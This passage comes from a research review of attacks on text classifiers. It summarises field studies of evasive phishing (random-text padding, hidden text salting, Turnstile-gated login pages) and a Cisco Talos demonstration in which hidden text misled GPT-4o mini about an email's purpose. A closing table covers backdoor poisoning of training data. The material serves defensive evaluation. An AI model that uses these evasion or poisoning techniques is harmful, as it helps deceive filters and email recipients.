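More recent field data suggest that phishers try both to convince the reader and to confuse the filter, often with different parts of the same message. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied 5,181 malicious emails sent to five companies between January and October 2024. All had passed the companies' commercial filters. Employees then reported them as suspicious, and experts confirmed they were malicious.

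About half of the emails (49.6%) contained no link or other web content. These were generally fraud attempts that asked for a reply, such as a plain message from a supposed supplier about an unpaid bill. Such an email has to read like normal business correspondence. Another 1,551 led to working fake login pages, and 73% of these copied a login page belonging to one of the five companies. That level of preparation suggests the attackers cared what recipients noticed.

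At least 270 emails, or about 5%, contained a fraudulent request followed by many line breaks and a long stretch of random text. The random text may have diluted the signs of fraud that a filter looks for. A recipient could read the request at the top without scrolling down to the random text. The attacker only needs to keep that text out of sight, even though it would look absurd to anyone who saw it.

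Much of the other evasion did not involve wording. Of the 1,267 emails meant to steal login details, 74% led to pages protected by Cloudflare Turnstile, a service that many legitimate websites use to keep out automated visitors. Here it keeps out the security programs that check links, which a more robust text classifier would not prevent.

The emails Boulila and colleagues collected are limited evidence about stealth. Every email in the study had made at least one employee suspicious, so the most convincing ones are missing. The researchers also couldn't see inside the commercial filters, so they don't know which technique got each email through.

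Attackers can separate what the reader sees from what the filter reads more thoroughly by hiding text in an email. In *Too salty to handle*, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reports widespread use of "hidden text salting" in malicious emails it monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. In this technique, an email's formatting makes irrelevant text invisible on the screen but leaves it in the source code. One scam that impersonated PayPal contained the hidden sentence "Great news, we've got your order". A phishing email in English contained hidden French words, which led Microsoft's software to misidentify its language.

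Hidden text comes even closer than lookalike letters to the invisible noise in image attacks. The recipient sees a normal message, so the hidden text doesn't change its meaning for them or make them suspicious. But a program can find hidden text too, if its developers know to look for it. Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before the classifier reads the message. This would undo the attack without making the classifier itself more robust.

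Cisco Talos examined emails that customers had reclassified between 30 July and 1 September 2025, and found that formatting that can hide content was far more common in spam than in legitimate messages. That formatting also has innocent uses, such as adapting an email to a phone screen, so a filter that blocked every message containing it would block some legitimate ones. Reclassified emails are also an unusual sample.

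Language models can also read the hidden text. In a demonstration, Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini the source code of a phishing email and asked for its purpose. The model correctly answered that the email requested an action. After the researchers added a little hidden text, it answered that the email was about scheduling a meeting. The model is small and old by current standards, and Cisco sells email security, so the example is best taken as a warning about the design mistake of giving a classifier text that the recipient can't see. A stronger model might not make this error, but any classifier given that text is classifying a different message from the one the recipient sees.

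None of these field reports covers abusive posts. Chen and colleagues give five examples of such posts from Chinese social media, in which users altered characters or added irrelevant words. The examples fit their argument, but five cases can't show how common such edits are or how often they work.

### Four scenarios

The evidence supports different tests for different attackers. In all four scenarios below, a test should also report the classifier's clean accuracy and the false-alarm rate of any filter. The table assumes that the attacker is trying to get text past a system in use. A developer looking for faults offline doesn't need to avoid notice, which is why Singh and colleagues could defend GAversary's unrealistic edits.

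| Scenario | Who must not notice | Who may notice | Scores that a test should report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse on a social network | The automated filter, and the operator if the attack needs many attempts | Readers, as long as they understand the abuse | End-to-end success rate for a stated number of queries; share of altered posts that people still find abusive |
| Phishing | The email filter and the recipient | Nobody who could warn the recipient in time | End-to-end success rate; share of recipients fooled, compared with unaltered phishing |
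| False news | The automated filter and the readers it is meant to persuade | Readers who already want to spread the story | End-to-end success rate; share of texts that keep the false claim; suspicion, compared with unaltered articles |
| Poisoned training data | People and programs that check the data, and the developer who tests the finished classifier | People who never see the training data or the triggered texts | Success rate on a backdoored and a clean classifier; share of poisoned texts that each check misses; how often ordinary phrases set off the backdoor |
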